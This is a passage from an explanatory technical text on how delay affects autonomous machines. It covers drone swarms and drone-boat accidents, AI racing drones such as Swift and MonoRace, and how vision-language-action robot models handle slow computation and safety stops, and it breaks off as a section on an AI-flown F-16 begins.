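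Each drone weighed 365 grams and ran the network on a $21 computer. The supplement to *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics* reports that the camera took 15 pictures a second and the network processed each one in about 4 ms. Excluding the camera's own processing time, the drone therefore acted on images at most about 70 ms old, compared with 300 ms for the radio data in the worked example.

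In the gate test, a motion-capture system, which tracks objects with cameras around the room, gave each drone its own speed and the direction of its destination. It gave the drones no information about one another. Outdoors, the drones would need another source for their speed and the direction of their destination, or a network trained to work without that information. The study's best-known results, speeds of up to 20 m/s in a forest and a 90 per cent success rate, come from drones flying alone.

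### A language model as choreographer

In *SwarmGPT*, Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4, a large language model, to design drone shows set to music. A user can ask in plain words for changes such as faster movement. The model proposes a choreography, and a safety filter then changes each drone's path only as much as needed to keep the drones apart and within their physical limits.

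When the model had to write coordinates for every drone, it produced a valid choreography about half the time for 10 drones, less than 20 per cent of the time for 50, and never for the largest groups. It did much better when it chose from 12 ready-made movements, such as a wave or a spiral. With up to two chances to correct its mistakes, it then succeeded 85 to 100 per cent of the time, even with 200 simulated drones. These rates measure only whether the choreography was usable, so they don't show whether a flight was safe.

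The flight needs the filter to be safe, because ready-made movements that are individually free of collisions can still cause one when the group switches between them. In simulated shows, the filter removed the collisions that the unfiltered paths would have caused. With 20 drones, it moved the paths by an average of 8 cm for the ready-made movements and 23 cm for written coordinates.

Schuck and colleagues also flew up to 20 small drones indoors. The filter calculates each drone's path separately, taking the others' predicted paths into account, but it does this on a central computer before takeoff. The drones don't exchange messages, so SwarmGPT is closer to the Orlando show than to the other groups in this section.

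Planning before takeoff lets the language model take several seconds to answer and lets the user preview the result in a simulation, but the filter can't respond to a motor that fails during the show. The filter could run in real time for groups of this size, but Schuck and colleagues computed the paths in advance to avoid delays and make sure the filter found a solution.

### The US Navy's drone boats

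Two US Navy tests in 2025 failed in simpler ways. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel built by BlackSea Technologies at a harbour in California. The vessel received an accidental command and accelerated, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* (2026). It capsized the support boat and threw the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

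In July 2025 a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit its starboard side, flew over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters published videos of the collision on 20 August and reported that the rival companies BlackSea and Saronic had built the two boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) described the crash as apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind.

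An anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that a combination of software failures and human error caused both accidents. The causes included communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment.

After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. Reuters did not establish that this software caused either accident. An L3Harris executive said the company stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The Pentagon described its testing as "competitive and iterative" but did not answer questions about what caused the accidents.

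The AI Incident Database added the capsizing in June 2026. Its entry gives the same causes but cites only one news report from 2025, so it does not independently confirm them.

Both accidents could have happened without a subtle failure of group behaviour. A vessel under tow doesn't need its engine, so a physical switch that disconnected the throttle would have blocked the inadvertent command. In the collision, the second boat had to avoid an obstacle that wasn't moving under its own power.

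A system that relies on radio can misjudge the position of a stalled boat. Suppose a boat reports a speed of 10 m/s, then stalls and its transmitter fails. Five seconds later, a neighbour that predicted its position from that message would expect it to be 50 metres past its last reported position. The neighbour should instead assume that the boat could be anywhere between those two points, or use radar or a camera to find it.

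The published accounts don't establish whether the stalled boat was still transmitting or what the other boat's sensors detected. Regardless, the crew could have stopped the nearby boats until the stalled one was working again.

### Jamming and human approval

The Navy's boats were part of an effort to build fleets that can move in swarms without human command. Ukraine's sea drones are mostly remote-controlled, according to Reuters. Because a person steers each one, jamming the radio link can prevent the operator from steering the boat or approving what it does next.

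A boat that navigates by itself could still avoid its neighbours during jamming if its sensors still worked. But a person who can't contact the boat can't approve anything new or withdraw an earlier approval. The phrase "without human command" describes how the boats would move, not who would have to approve the use of a weapon. For safety, approvals should expire when contact is lost, and the boat should then stop or return.

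Jamming can also block satellite positioning. *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (2025) simulated this in tests with three hovering drones. All three stopped using satellite data at the same moment and relied on their motion sensors and their positions relative to one another. They stayed in formation without colliding, but the whole group drifted 100 metres, at up to 7 m/s.

The drones could measure their distance from one another but not their position over the ground, so a geofence based on satellite positioning would not have stopped the drift. A jammed group would need another fixed reference, such as a camera that tracks the ground, or an order to land before it drifted too far.

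### How one error spreads

If one drone's position estimate is wrong by 10 metres, its neighbours steer around empty air and may fly into the real drone. Other drones then react to those neighbours. If each drone copies half of the movement of the one before it, a 10-metre swerve shrinks to 5 metres in the first drone to react and about 0.6 metres in the fourth. If each drone instead moves 20 per cent further than the one before it, the swerve grows to about 21 metres in the fourth.

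Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, studied how a swarm's reactions depend on its settings. They flew ten drones outdoors using rules modelled on schools of fish. Each drone responded to only two neighbours, and two settings controlled how strongly it matched their direction and moved towards them. The drones milled around in a loose cluster when matching was weak and flew in the same direction when it was strong.

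The group was most responsive between these two states. When another drone flew at it, the group turned together, spread out briefly and lined up again within seconds. This helps when the threat is real, but the same settings would presumably make the group more sensitive to false alarms.

The responsive range was also hard to predict. It lay at matching strengths of 0.05 to 0.075 in simulation but 0.1 to 0.2 outdoors, partly because the simulation used a simplified model of the drone. In simulation, 20 drones needed considerably stronger matching to line up than ten did, so a setting that works for a small group may be wrong for a larger one.

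Crowding can cause collisions even when every drone has correct information, because a drone that avoids one neighbour may move towards another. In the simulations in *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026), all 720 runs without a safety filter had collisions, and the same runs with the filter had none. Across 21,088 runs of the main controller with the filter, drones overlapped slightly in five runs. Four of these involved traffic jams in groups of 150 or 300 drones, where the filter repeatedly found no safe move and chose the least unsafe one.

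Braking, as in the test by Phillips and colleagues, is a good way to stop this kind of spread. A hovering drone's box shrinks almost to the size of its position error, so its neighbours have less to avoid. Braking works only while the drone has room to stop and enough battery to hover. Comparing radio positions with camera images would help protect against a bad position estimate. If the two disagree, the drone can keep clear of both places.

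Errors in shared software are harder to contain because they cause common-mode failures, in which every vehicle fails in the same way. Phillips and colleagues installed identical software on all eight of their drones, with a limit of 5 ms for calculating each box. In the first flights, the calculation took up to 15 or 16 ms on every drone because the program started another round whenever any time remained, even if there wasn't enough to finish it. The overrun was harmless because each drone had half a second for the whole check. A corrected version kept close to the limit.

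With a tighter schedule, the same mistake could have disabled collision checking on all eight drones at once. Operators can reduce this risk by trying an update on one drone, well away from the others, before installing it on the rest. Flying old and new versions side by side is also risky because two drones with different rules for giving way may both turn in the same direction.

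## Racing drones and the cost of delay at high speed

Drone racing shows the effect of delay more clearly than group flight, because the course is fixed and each drone mostly has to track its own position. In first-person-view racing, pilots steer drones through a series of gates, sometimes at more than 100 km/h, while wearing goggles that show live video from the drone. Since 2022, drones flown by AI have beaten several of the best human pilots.

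*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports a delay between sensing and acting of about 40 ms for the racing system Swift and 220 ms for expert pilots. At 25 m/s (90 km/h), a drone travels 1.0 metre in 40 ms and 5.5 metres in 220 ms.

The human figure comes from *Human-Piloted Drone Racing* (2021), a study of 21 pilots whose steering followed their eye movements by 220 ms on average. The pilots also looked at gates up to 1.5 seconds before reaching them. On a familiar course, a pilot can therefore start a turn early enough to offset the delay, so the 5.5 metres flown during it matter mainly when something unexpected happens.

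### Where the milliseconds go

The table compares Swift with MonoRace, which Delft University of Technology raced in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. The MonoRace figures come from *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026).

| Stage | Swift | MonoRace |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | One image every 33 ms | One image every 11 ms |
| Image processing | 40 ms to find the gates | 17 ms total image delay (value used in simulation) |
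| State estimation | Camera-and-motion estimate every 10 ms | Accelerometer reading every 1 ms |
| Policy computation | 8 ms per command | One command every 2 ms |

The total delay isn't the sum of these times, because the stages overlap. For example, Swift's gate detector runs alongside a faster position estimate and corrects the estimate's drift.

The delay starts with the camera's exposure. During a 5 ms exposure, a drone flying at 25 m/s moves 12.5 cm, which blurs nearby objects. A shorter exposure reduces the blur but lets in less light. MonoRace's camera also records each image row by row, so a fast turn distorts the shape of the gates in the image.

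The image-processing software then finds the corners of the gates and uses a map of the course to work out the drone's position from where the corners appear in the image. By then the image is slightly old, so MonoRace corrects its estimate of where the drone was when the camera took the picture, then adds the movement the motion sensors have measured since. In simulation, this reduced the typical position error from 29 cm to 10 cm. The same correction wouldn't work for tracking a person or another drone, because the motion sensors measure only the movement of the drone that carries them.

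After the policy sends a command, the motors need time to change speed. MonoRace's motors complete 63 per cent of a change in about 25 ms (their time constant) and 95 per cent in about 75 ms. The drone also has to tilt before its propellers can push it sideways. *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) added the time this tilt takes to an earlier formula for the highest safe speed, which had treated the drone as a single point. At 600 degrees per second, a 60-degree tilt takes 0.1 s, during which a drone flying at 25 m/s travels 2.5 metres.

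In *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, Mandaokar and Rinner (2026) measured most of this sequence on a drone that used radar to dodge thrown balls. Processing a radar frame took about 14 ms, and the software typically needed another 61 ms to decide to dodge. Moving the drone out of the way took 330 ms, about 80 per cent of the total.

For a drone that can see only 2 metres ahead and accelerate at 10 m/s², cutting sensor latency from 26 to 7 ms would raise the calculated maximum safe speed from 3.38 to 3.49 m/s. Doubling the sensing range would double the safe speed.

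Delay matters more for a drone that can accelerate harder. Ignoring the time to tilt, the time needed to move sideways by a distance y at acceleration a is:

t = √(2y/a)

A drone accelerating from rest at 10 m/s² takes 0.4 s to move 0.8 metres, while a more agile drone accelerating at 50 m/s² takes only 0.18 s. A 220 ms delay would last longer than the more agile drone's manoeuvre.

### Swift against three champions

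Kaufmann and colleagues trained Swift by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its policy to get a higher score. The policy gained points for approaching the next gate, keeping it in view and flying smoothly, and lost points for crashing. Training ran 100 simulated drones in parallel and took 50 minutes on one workstation.

The simulated drone didn't behave exactly like the real one, so Kaufmann and colleagues recorded about 50 seconds of real flight on the track while a motion-capture system measured the drone's true position. They used the recordings to model the errors in the simulator's physics and in the drone's position estimates, added these errors to the simulation, and trained the policy further.

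Swift then raced three human champions over three laps of an indoor course with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practise, and their drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift's. Swift won 15 of the 25 races:

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift lost ten races, four after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it flew too slowly. It also set the fastest race time, beating the best human time by half a second.

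It is unclear how much of this advantage came from the shorter delay, because the races compared whole systems that also differed in other ways. Swift left the starting podium 120 ms earlier on average, which must be partly due to its faster reaction. But it also gained time by flying tighter turns, possibly because its training optimised a longer stretch of the course than pilots plan at once. Swift had motion sensors, while the pilots could not feel their drones move, but the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

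### One camera in Abu Dhabi

Swift had raced in a setting its developers controlled. At the races in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organisers supplied the drones, chose the hall and banned external tracking. Each AI drone carried one forward-facing camera, motion sensors and its own computer. The course had 11 gates with openings 1.5 metres wide, and each race was two laps.

MonoRace won the time trial and reached a top speed of 28.23 m/s (about 102 km/h) on the course. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports that another team, which finished on the podium in several events, reached 43.2 km/h in the time trial.

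MonoRace also beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament and flew its fastest run, 16.56 seconds, in the semi-final. The organisers' results give no finishing times for the champions in their races against it, and no time for either side in the final. The best human time in the other heats was 19.14 seconds. MonoRace was clearly faster, but whether a drone completed the course also decided many of the races.

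When the A2RL Drone Championship returned in January 2026, the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi research centre, set the fastest AI time of 12.032 seconds, ahead of the Delft team's 12.832, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). But the institute's drone lost a best-of-nine final to the human pilot MinChan Kim.

Human pilot Minchan Kim and an AI drone were tied 4–4 in Abu Dhabi when the drone hit a gate in the last race and could not recover, according to Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*. Kim had often let the drone lead early while he flew more carefully. A researcher on the institute's team said the difference was that Kim could crash and carry on.

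### The gap between simulation and real flight

The Delft team could not use motion capture at the competition, so it closed the gap by estimating the drone's physical properties from flight data and varying them at random during training. In each simulated flight, the propellers might push harder or the motors respond more slowly than estimated. For MonoRace's most reliable policy, the team varied most properties by up to 50 per cent either way.

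Randomising alone may not be enough. When Kaufmann and colleagues tested a policy trained this way in simulations with realistic aerodynamics or sensor errors, it never completed a lap. MonoRace may have done better because its training started from measurements of the real drone and varied the drone's properties widely, but the two studies used different drones and courses.

The simulator predicted MonoRace's race times well but its crash rates poorly. Bahnam and colleagues flew each of six policies 100 times in simulation, and each policy completed about 90 per cent of its flights. In real flights, the most reliable policy completed 38 of 43 (88 per cent), while the one that won the time trial completed 5 of 7 (71 per cent). Seven flights are too few to measure reliability, since that result is compatible with a true completion rate anywhere from about 29 to 96 per cent.

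The simulator modelled forces and motors but not the errors software makes when it estimates position from images. A simulated crash rate therefore reflects only the causes of crashes included in the simulation. A delivery company that tested its drones only in simulated dry weather would not learn how they respond to rain.

### Why racing drones crash

Both crashes of MonoRace's time-trial policy began when hard turns and vibration pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 g (16 times the acceleration due to gravity), making its readings wildly wrong. The position estimate then drifted, and the drone flew into a gate while correctly following this inaccurate estimate.

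To address this, the team had the software compare each reading with a prediction from a model of the drone's physics. If the two differed by too much, the software used the prediction and relied more on the camera. The drone completed two of four flights without this check and all three flights with it.

The camera's long cables bent under high thrust and picked up electrical interference, which corrupted between 8 and 75 per cent of the images across ten flights. The drone completed the course with half its images corrupted, but two of the ten flights ended in crashes. The camera failed completely in one, and in the other the drone flew more than 25 metres without a usable image, passed through one gate and hit the next.

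Hard manoeuvres could make the accelerometer and the camera fail together, a common-mode failure. The software relied more on the camera when the accelerometer failed, which was also when the camera was most likely to fail. The team later fixed the cable problem.

A change in lighting can make a racing drone crash even when no part is broken. Swift's gate detector depended on the course looking as it had in training, so different lighting could make it miss a gate. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training it in more varied conditions. MonoRace's developers similarly trained their detector on mostly artificial images with varied backgrounds, brightness and blur, but it still depends on the gates being square.

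Other aircraft are harder to handle because they move and disturb the air. Neither Swift nor MonoRace could detect them. In a four-drone race in April 2025, MonoRace caught up with a slower drone and flew into it. In another four-drone race in January 2026, according to the Khaleej Times report, two drones hit gates almost immediately, a third spun off course, and only the fourth finished.

### Rescue and delivery drones

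Winning a race is weak evidence that a drone is reliable. MonoRace's most reliable policy had five mishaps in 43 flights of about 23 seconds each, or about one every three minutes of flight. Most were due to development or hardware problems, and racing drones fly near their limits, so a delivery drone should do far better. But its mishap rate would have to be millions of times lower to meet the European target over a suburb. At top speed, MonoRace's 966-gram drone has about 385 joules of kinetic energy, nearly twice that of the drone that injured the boy in Orlando.

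Some of the methods should transfer well. Any drone can correct for the age of its images and check its sensors against a physics model. MonoRace's control policy is also small enough to run on the drone's flight controller, so it doesn't need a network connection or a powerful computer.

Faster reactions would help a delivery drone less than they help a racer. Suppose a drone flying at 30 m/s has to move 3 metres sideways to avoid an obstacle and can accelerate at 3 m/s². The manoeuvre takes 1.4 seconds, and the drone travels 42 metres forward in that time. A reaction delay of 220 ms adds 6.6 metres to that distance, and a delay of 40 ms adds 1.2 metres. Even with the shorter delay, the drone has to detect the obstacle from more than 43 metres away.

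Racing barely tests obstacle detection. According to Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*, the Delft team trained its system to adapt rather than to fly one specific track. The system could cope with variations in the drone and the images, but it still had a map of every gate. Its image network learned to pick out gates, so it could treat a person or a cable as background. Amazon's drones hit cables while climbing out of yards, where an earlier warning would probably have helped more than a faster motor command.

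The radar experiment comes closer to this problem because the balls were not on a map. The drone avoided them in all 59 flight tests, at closing speeds of up to 14.6 m/s. In separate tests, the radar located balls about as accurately in smoke as in clear air, which could help a rescue drone in a burning building. However, by the 3/n rule, 59 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5 per cent. Mandaokar and Rinner did not test people or cables, and a thin cable may reflect much less of the radar signal than a ball.

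Rescue and delivery drones also need a different response to uncertainty. MonoRace's control policy treats its position estimate as exact, so it has no way to slow down when the estimate becomes unreliable. It made sense for the drone to continue for 25 metres without a usable image in a race, where stopping would have meant losing. A drone flying over a street should slow down and find somewhere to land, and its developers would have to train it to do so.

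## Robots that must move while a large model is still computing

A racing drone's control policy takes a few milliseconds to compute a command, but the large models that now steer robot arms and humanoids often take a tenth of a second or more. These vision-language-action models (VLAs) turn camera images, joint positions and an instruction such as "put the cup in the box" into movements. Most build on models trained on pictures and text from the internet, which helps them handle objects and phrases that weren't in their robot training data.

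A robot's motors need commands at a steady rate. An arm that runs at 50 commands a second needs one every 20 ms, and some humanoids need one every 5 ms. If the model takes 100 ms to respond, the arm executes five commands while it waits. During that time, a mug may start to slide or a person may reach across the table.

### Where the computing time goes

In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 openly available VLAs on computers small enough to fit on a robot. On one of these, Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a single answer took between 77 ms and 6.3 seconds. Model size explained at most 15 per cent of the variation. The number of steps the model needed to produce its movements mattered much more.

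The slowest model, VLA-0, generates its movements as 208 pieces of text, one at a time, with a separate pass through the model for each. Many of the faster models use flow matching, which starts with random numbers for a whole sequence of movements and refines them all together in a few steps.

Xu and colleagues used better software to cut the computing time of π0.5, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, from 318 to 44 ms on the same computer. However, some of their changes altered the model's output. One could flip a command to the gripper, which might make a robot drop what it was holding. A faster version of a model therefore needs new safety tests, even if nobody has retrained it.

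### Action chunks

A VLA usually outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movements for the robot to carry out. Physical Intelligence's models produce 50 movements at a time, enough for one second. With the company's early models, the robot carried out part of a chunk, stopped while the model computed the next one, and then continued, according to Physical Intelligence's *Real-Time Action Chunking with Large Models* (2025).

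The pauses slow the robot down. If it carries out S movements, spaced Δt seconds apart, and then waits L seconds for the next chunk, its average rate is:

f = S / (L + SΔt)

*vla.cpp* (2026) describes an arm that made 25 movements at 20 a second, then waited for the model before moving again. Dividing 25 by the total time spent moving and waiting gives 18.4 movements a second for a wait of 0.11 seconds and 5.1 for a wait of 3.65 seconds. The measured rates were 17.7 and 5.0. Pauses can also cause mistakes, because the recordings used to train the model don't contain them.

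Alternatively, the model can compute the next chunk while the robot carries out the current one. This removes the pauses but creates two problems.

The first problem is that the robot acts on an old image. If a chunk of movements takes 100 ms to compute, the image it is based on is 100 ms old when the chunk arrives, and gets older as the robot carries out the movements. Long chunks can hide this delay because the robot keeps moving without a pause. At 20 movements a second, a robot takes 2.5 seconds to carry out 50 movements, so a model that computes them in 2 seconds keeps up, but every movement is based on an image at least 2 seconds old.

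The second problem is a jerk where one chunk meets the next. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an old chunk that would take the robot over an obstacle and a new one that would take it under. Both plans are reasonable, but switching between them halfway causes a sharp acceleration. Averaging them may be worse, because the averaged path can run into the obstacle.

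### Real-time chunking, step by step

Black and colleagues' solution, real-time chunking, makes each new chunk continue the movement already under way. It works with existing flow-matching models without retraining them. On their robots, the procedure was as follows:

1. The robot carries out at least 25 of the 50 movements after the previous computation began. The program then takes the latest image and starts computing the next chunk.
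2. The program estimates how long this will take, using the longest of the last ten delays.
3. It freezes the movements at the start of the new chunk that the robot will already have made by the time the chunk is ready. These keep their values from the old chunk.
4. It fills in the rest. Where the old chunk still has movements left, the new ones have to match them closely at first and less closely later on. Beyond the end of the old chunk, the model has a free choice.
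5. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready, and the program records the actual delay.

The method resembles inpainting, in which an image model fills in a missing part of a photograph to match its surroundings. At each refinement step, the program estimates the finished chunk, compares it with the old one, and pushes the new movements towards the old ones where they overlap. Black and colleagues had to limit the strength of this push because the movements diverged when it was too strong.

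The number of frozen movements, d, is the computing time divided by the time between commands, rounded down. At 50 commands a second, each command lasts 20 ms, so 100 ms of computing means 5 frozen movements and 300 ms means 15:

| Computing time | Frozen | Partly matched to the old chunk | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 300 ms | 15 | 10 | 25 |

A weight between 0 and 1 sets how closely each of the partly matched movements has to follow the old chunk:

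w = c(eᶜ − 1) / (e − 1)

Here e is about 2.718, and c falls in equal steps from just under 1 to just above 0. If computing takes 100 ms, the sixth movement has a weight of 0.88, the sixteenth 0.17 and the twenty-fifth almost zero. The robot therefore continues smoothly at first but can change its plan within half a second.

If the computation takes longer than estimated, the robot keeps making old movements that only partly match the new chunk, so the switch to the new chunk may be rougher. If the estimate is too long, the program freezes more movements than necessary, which slightly delays the robot's response to the new image.

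### Matches, cables and laundry

Black and colleagues tested the method with π0.5 on two-armed robots. The six tasks were lighting a candle with a match, plugging in a network cable, making a bed, folding a shirt, folding a mixed batch of laundry and putting dishes in a sink. They ran each task ten times per setting, which came to 480 runs and 28 hours of robot time. The normal delay lasted about 6 movements, and adding 100 or 200 ms raised it to about 11 or 16.

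They plotted their results instead of listing success rates. Their main measure was throughput, the share of the task completed divided by the time taken. With real-time chunking, throughput stayed the same when they added 200 ms of delay, while it fell steadily for robots that paused between chunks. Averaging the chunks failed completely at both added delays because the arms shook so much that they triggered the robot's protective stop.

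Some of the advantage came from removing the pauses. But real-time chunking still made faster progress after Black and colleagues subtracted the pauses from the other robots' times, which suggests that it made fewer mistakes. The difference in precision was clearest in the candle-lighting task, the only one that didn't allow a second attempt.

The averages over all six tasks are fairly convincing, although ten runs are too few to measure the success rate of any one task precisely. The tasks also suit the method. A shirt, for example, stays where the robot leaves it, so a plan based on a picture from half a second ago usually still works.

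### Follow-up work

Real-time chunking itself adds delay, because matching new movements to those already under way raised π0.5's computing time from 76 to 97 ms. In *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) avoided this by simulating delays during training, so that the model learned to continue from movements it could no longer change. In tests of making espresso and building cardboard boxes, the total delay was 108 ms, compared with 135 ms for the original method, and the two methods had similar task speed and success.

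*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a model that uses the same idea. The model takes 80 ms to compute a chunk on a desktop graphics card, and the robot always has enough committed movements to cover that time.

An independent comparison was less favourable to real-time chunking. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested several methods on 40 tasks with a simulated arm. The approximate success rates were:

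| Method | No delay | Delay of 20 movements |
|---|---|---|
| Switching chunks without any matching | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Delays of up to 8 movements simulated in training | 60% | 25% |
| Small network that corrects every movement | 70% | 58% |

The correcting network, called A2C2, runs at every control step and uses the newest image to adjust the next movement in the old chunk. This lets the robot respond to a change without waiting for the large model. Another method, which predicts where the robot itself will be when the chunk is ready, also performed well, but the simulation gave it the robot's true future position, which a real robot wouldn't have.

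Agouzoul's results may be consistent with the robot tests. The simulated arm used a different model and carried out all 50 movements of each chunk, whereas Black and colleagues' robots started a new computation after about 25. Using each image for longer probably made the delay more harmful. The comparison suggests that real-time chunking tolerates long delays only under certain conditions, and that when the delay is long, using newer images helps more than matching old movements.

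*FutureRTC* (2026) instead uses the old image to predict what the scene will be like when the robot acts. This could work well for a ball rolling across a table, but it can't predict a hand entering from outside the image.

### A slow model for the goal and a fast one for the joints

Some robots divide the work between two models instead. Figure's *Helix* describes one such system, which controls the upper body of the company's humanoids. A model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction 7 to 9 times a second. It passes a list of numbers that represents the goal to a second model with 80 million parameters, which sends 200 commands a second to the arms, hands, head and torso.

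The small model also receives the latest camera image, so it can follow a moving object without waiting for the large model. But it can't respond to movement faster than the camera captures it. If the camera took 30 images a second, the small model would issue six or seven commands for each image.

*Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a Google design in which a large model runs in a data centre and answers in under 160 ms, while a smaller decoder on the robot turns the answer into movements. It takes about 250 ms to get from an image to an action chunk. Each chunk contains several movements, so the robot still receives 50 commands a second, but about 12 commands pass between an image and the first movement based on it. The command rate is therefore a guide to how smoothly a robot can move, but a poor guide to how fast it can react.

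The successors of both systems move more of the computation closer to the motors. Helix 02 keeps the 200 Hz model and adds a third network that sends commands to the joints 1,000 times a second, according to *Introducing Helix 02*, a third-party summary of Figure's announcement. Google's Gemini Robotics On-Device runs on the robot's own computer. *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a review of the field, describes it as low-latency but gives no rate.

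A fast layer may have no newer information about the scene than the slow layer. In *Acting While Understanding* (2026), the fast module replans at every control step using the robot's current position, its recent movements and the slow module's latest output. A change elsewhere in the scene therefore affects the plan only after the slow module has processed a new image.

Layered designs also need a rule for when the slow model stops responding. Helix's fast model uses the most recent goal. If the slow model froze, the robot could keep smoothly pursuing an outdated goal, such as placing a glass on a table that someone had moved. A time limit on each goal would help. Updates normally arrive every 110 to 145 ms, so a gap of half a second would clearly indicate a fault.

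### Onboard or in a data centre

A data centre has faster processors than a robot can carry, but the images and movements have to cross a network. Agouzoul compares the options for π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, using estimates from Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*:

| Where the model runs | Estimated delay | Frozen movements at 50 a second |
|---|---|---|
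| On the robot (Jetson Thor) | 53 ms | 2 |
| Nearby server, Wi-Fi 7 | 8 ms | 0 |
| Nearby server, 4G | 73 ms | 3 |
| Data centre, fast connection | 23 ms | 1 |
| Data centre, 4G and slow connection | 273 ms | 13 |

By these estimates, a remote server with a good connection beats the robot's own computer, but they assume that the processors reach their full theoretical speed and that the network delay is constant. Jiang and colleagues found that a carefully tuned program reached 73 to 83 per cent of the predicted speed on one graphics card. Network delay is less predictable than processor speed. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) notes that the real delay varies with network traffic and server load, which makes it hard to estimate how many movements to freeze.

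For safety, the longest delay matters more than the average. A robot that usually gets an answer in 23 ms but occasionally waits two seconds needs a plan for those two seconds. Onboard computing avoids this problem and keeps images of people's homes off the network. With Xu and colleagues' optimisation, it can also be fast enough for many tasks.

Factories have a middle option, in which one local server runs the model for many robots. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) mentions earlier work that gives priority to the robots with the fewest movements left. This is a sensible way to share a busy server, but a server crash would be a common-mode failure, leaving every robot without new movements at about the same time.

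### When the connection drops

A robot that loses its connection can still carry out the remaining movements in its current chunk. With Black and colleagues' settings and a 100 ms delay, these last about 0.4 to 0.9 seconds, depending on when the connection fails. Their published procedure doesn't specify what should happen when the movements run out.

*Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) describes a separate part of the program that sends commands to the robot at a steady rate, so a slow network doesn't delay them. That part would also need a rule for what to send when the queue of commands is empty. Repeating the last command is safe only for some robots. If the command is a position, the arm stays where it is, but if it is a speed of 0.2 m/s, the arm moves another 20 cm every second.

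It would be better for the robot to start braking before the queue is empty. An arm moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 0.2 seconds to stop, or ten commands at 50 a second. If no new chunk has arrived when ten commands are left, the robot should use that time to stop.

Stopping isn't always enough, however. If a robot arm freezes while pouring coffee, the coffee keeps flowing. A robot that does such jobs needs a fail-operational response, such as a small onboard program that can turn the pot upright before the arm stops.

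### A hand that enters after the last image

These methods all help a robot keep moving smoothly when its information is old, but none guarantees that the robot will detect a hand that enters the scene after the last image was taken.

Suppose a person reaches towards an arm just after the program has taken a picture. With Black and colleagues' settings, the next picture comes 25 movements later, and the chunk based on it arrives after another 5 movements if computing takes 100 ms. The arm therefore moves for up to 0.6 seconds before the model can respond to the hand. At 1 m/s, it travels up to 60 cm in that time, or up to 80 cm if computing takes 300 ms.

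A robot that pauses between chunks stands still while the model computes, so it would move for only half a second based on one picture, even with the longer delay. Removing the pauses makes the robot faster and more precise, but it can then move farther before it responds to a person. Starting each computation as soon as the last one finishes would reduce the 0.6 seconds to 0.2, but the model would have to run much more often.

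A fast learned model that uses every new image, such as Helix's, could respond sooner, but its speed doesn't show that it will recognise a hand or stop. A2C2's simulated tests don't show this either, because they measured whether the arm completed its task and not whether it avoided people.

A separate safety controller below the learned models has to stop the arm. It needs its own sensors, such as a laser scanner or light curtain that can detect a person before contact, and must be able to brake the motors without waiting for a new chunk. If the controller responds in 20 ms, an arm moving at 1 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² stops within 12 cm. Waiting 0.6 seconds for a new chunk before braking would increase that distance to 70 cm.

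Force sensors in the joints are a useful backup when something blocks the scanner's view, but they respond only after the arm has touched the person. An arm relying on them has to move slowly enough for the contact to be harmless. At 0.25 m/s, with the same braking and response time, it would travel about 1 cm after contact.

The protective stop in Black and colleagues' tests belongs to this lower layer, but the arm's own shaking triggered it. Helix 02's joint-control network is fast enough for the job, but it was built to manage balance and contact. A safety controller also has to be simple enough for engineers to check separately, which is difficult with a network of 10 million parameters.

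Real-time chunking relies on the robot carrying out the frozen movements. If the safety controller stops the arm halfway through them, the next chunk may begin from a position the arm never reached. After such a stop, the program should discard both chunks, take a new picture and start again from rest once the person has moved away.

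## The AI-flown fighter jet and the monitor that can overrule it

A fighter jet has to keep flying, unlike a robot arm, which can stop and wait for a person to move away. A safety controller that overrules the jet's AI must therefore be able to fly the aircraft itself. Since December 2022, the US Air Force has tested this kind of protection on the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it.

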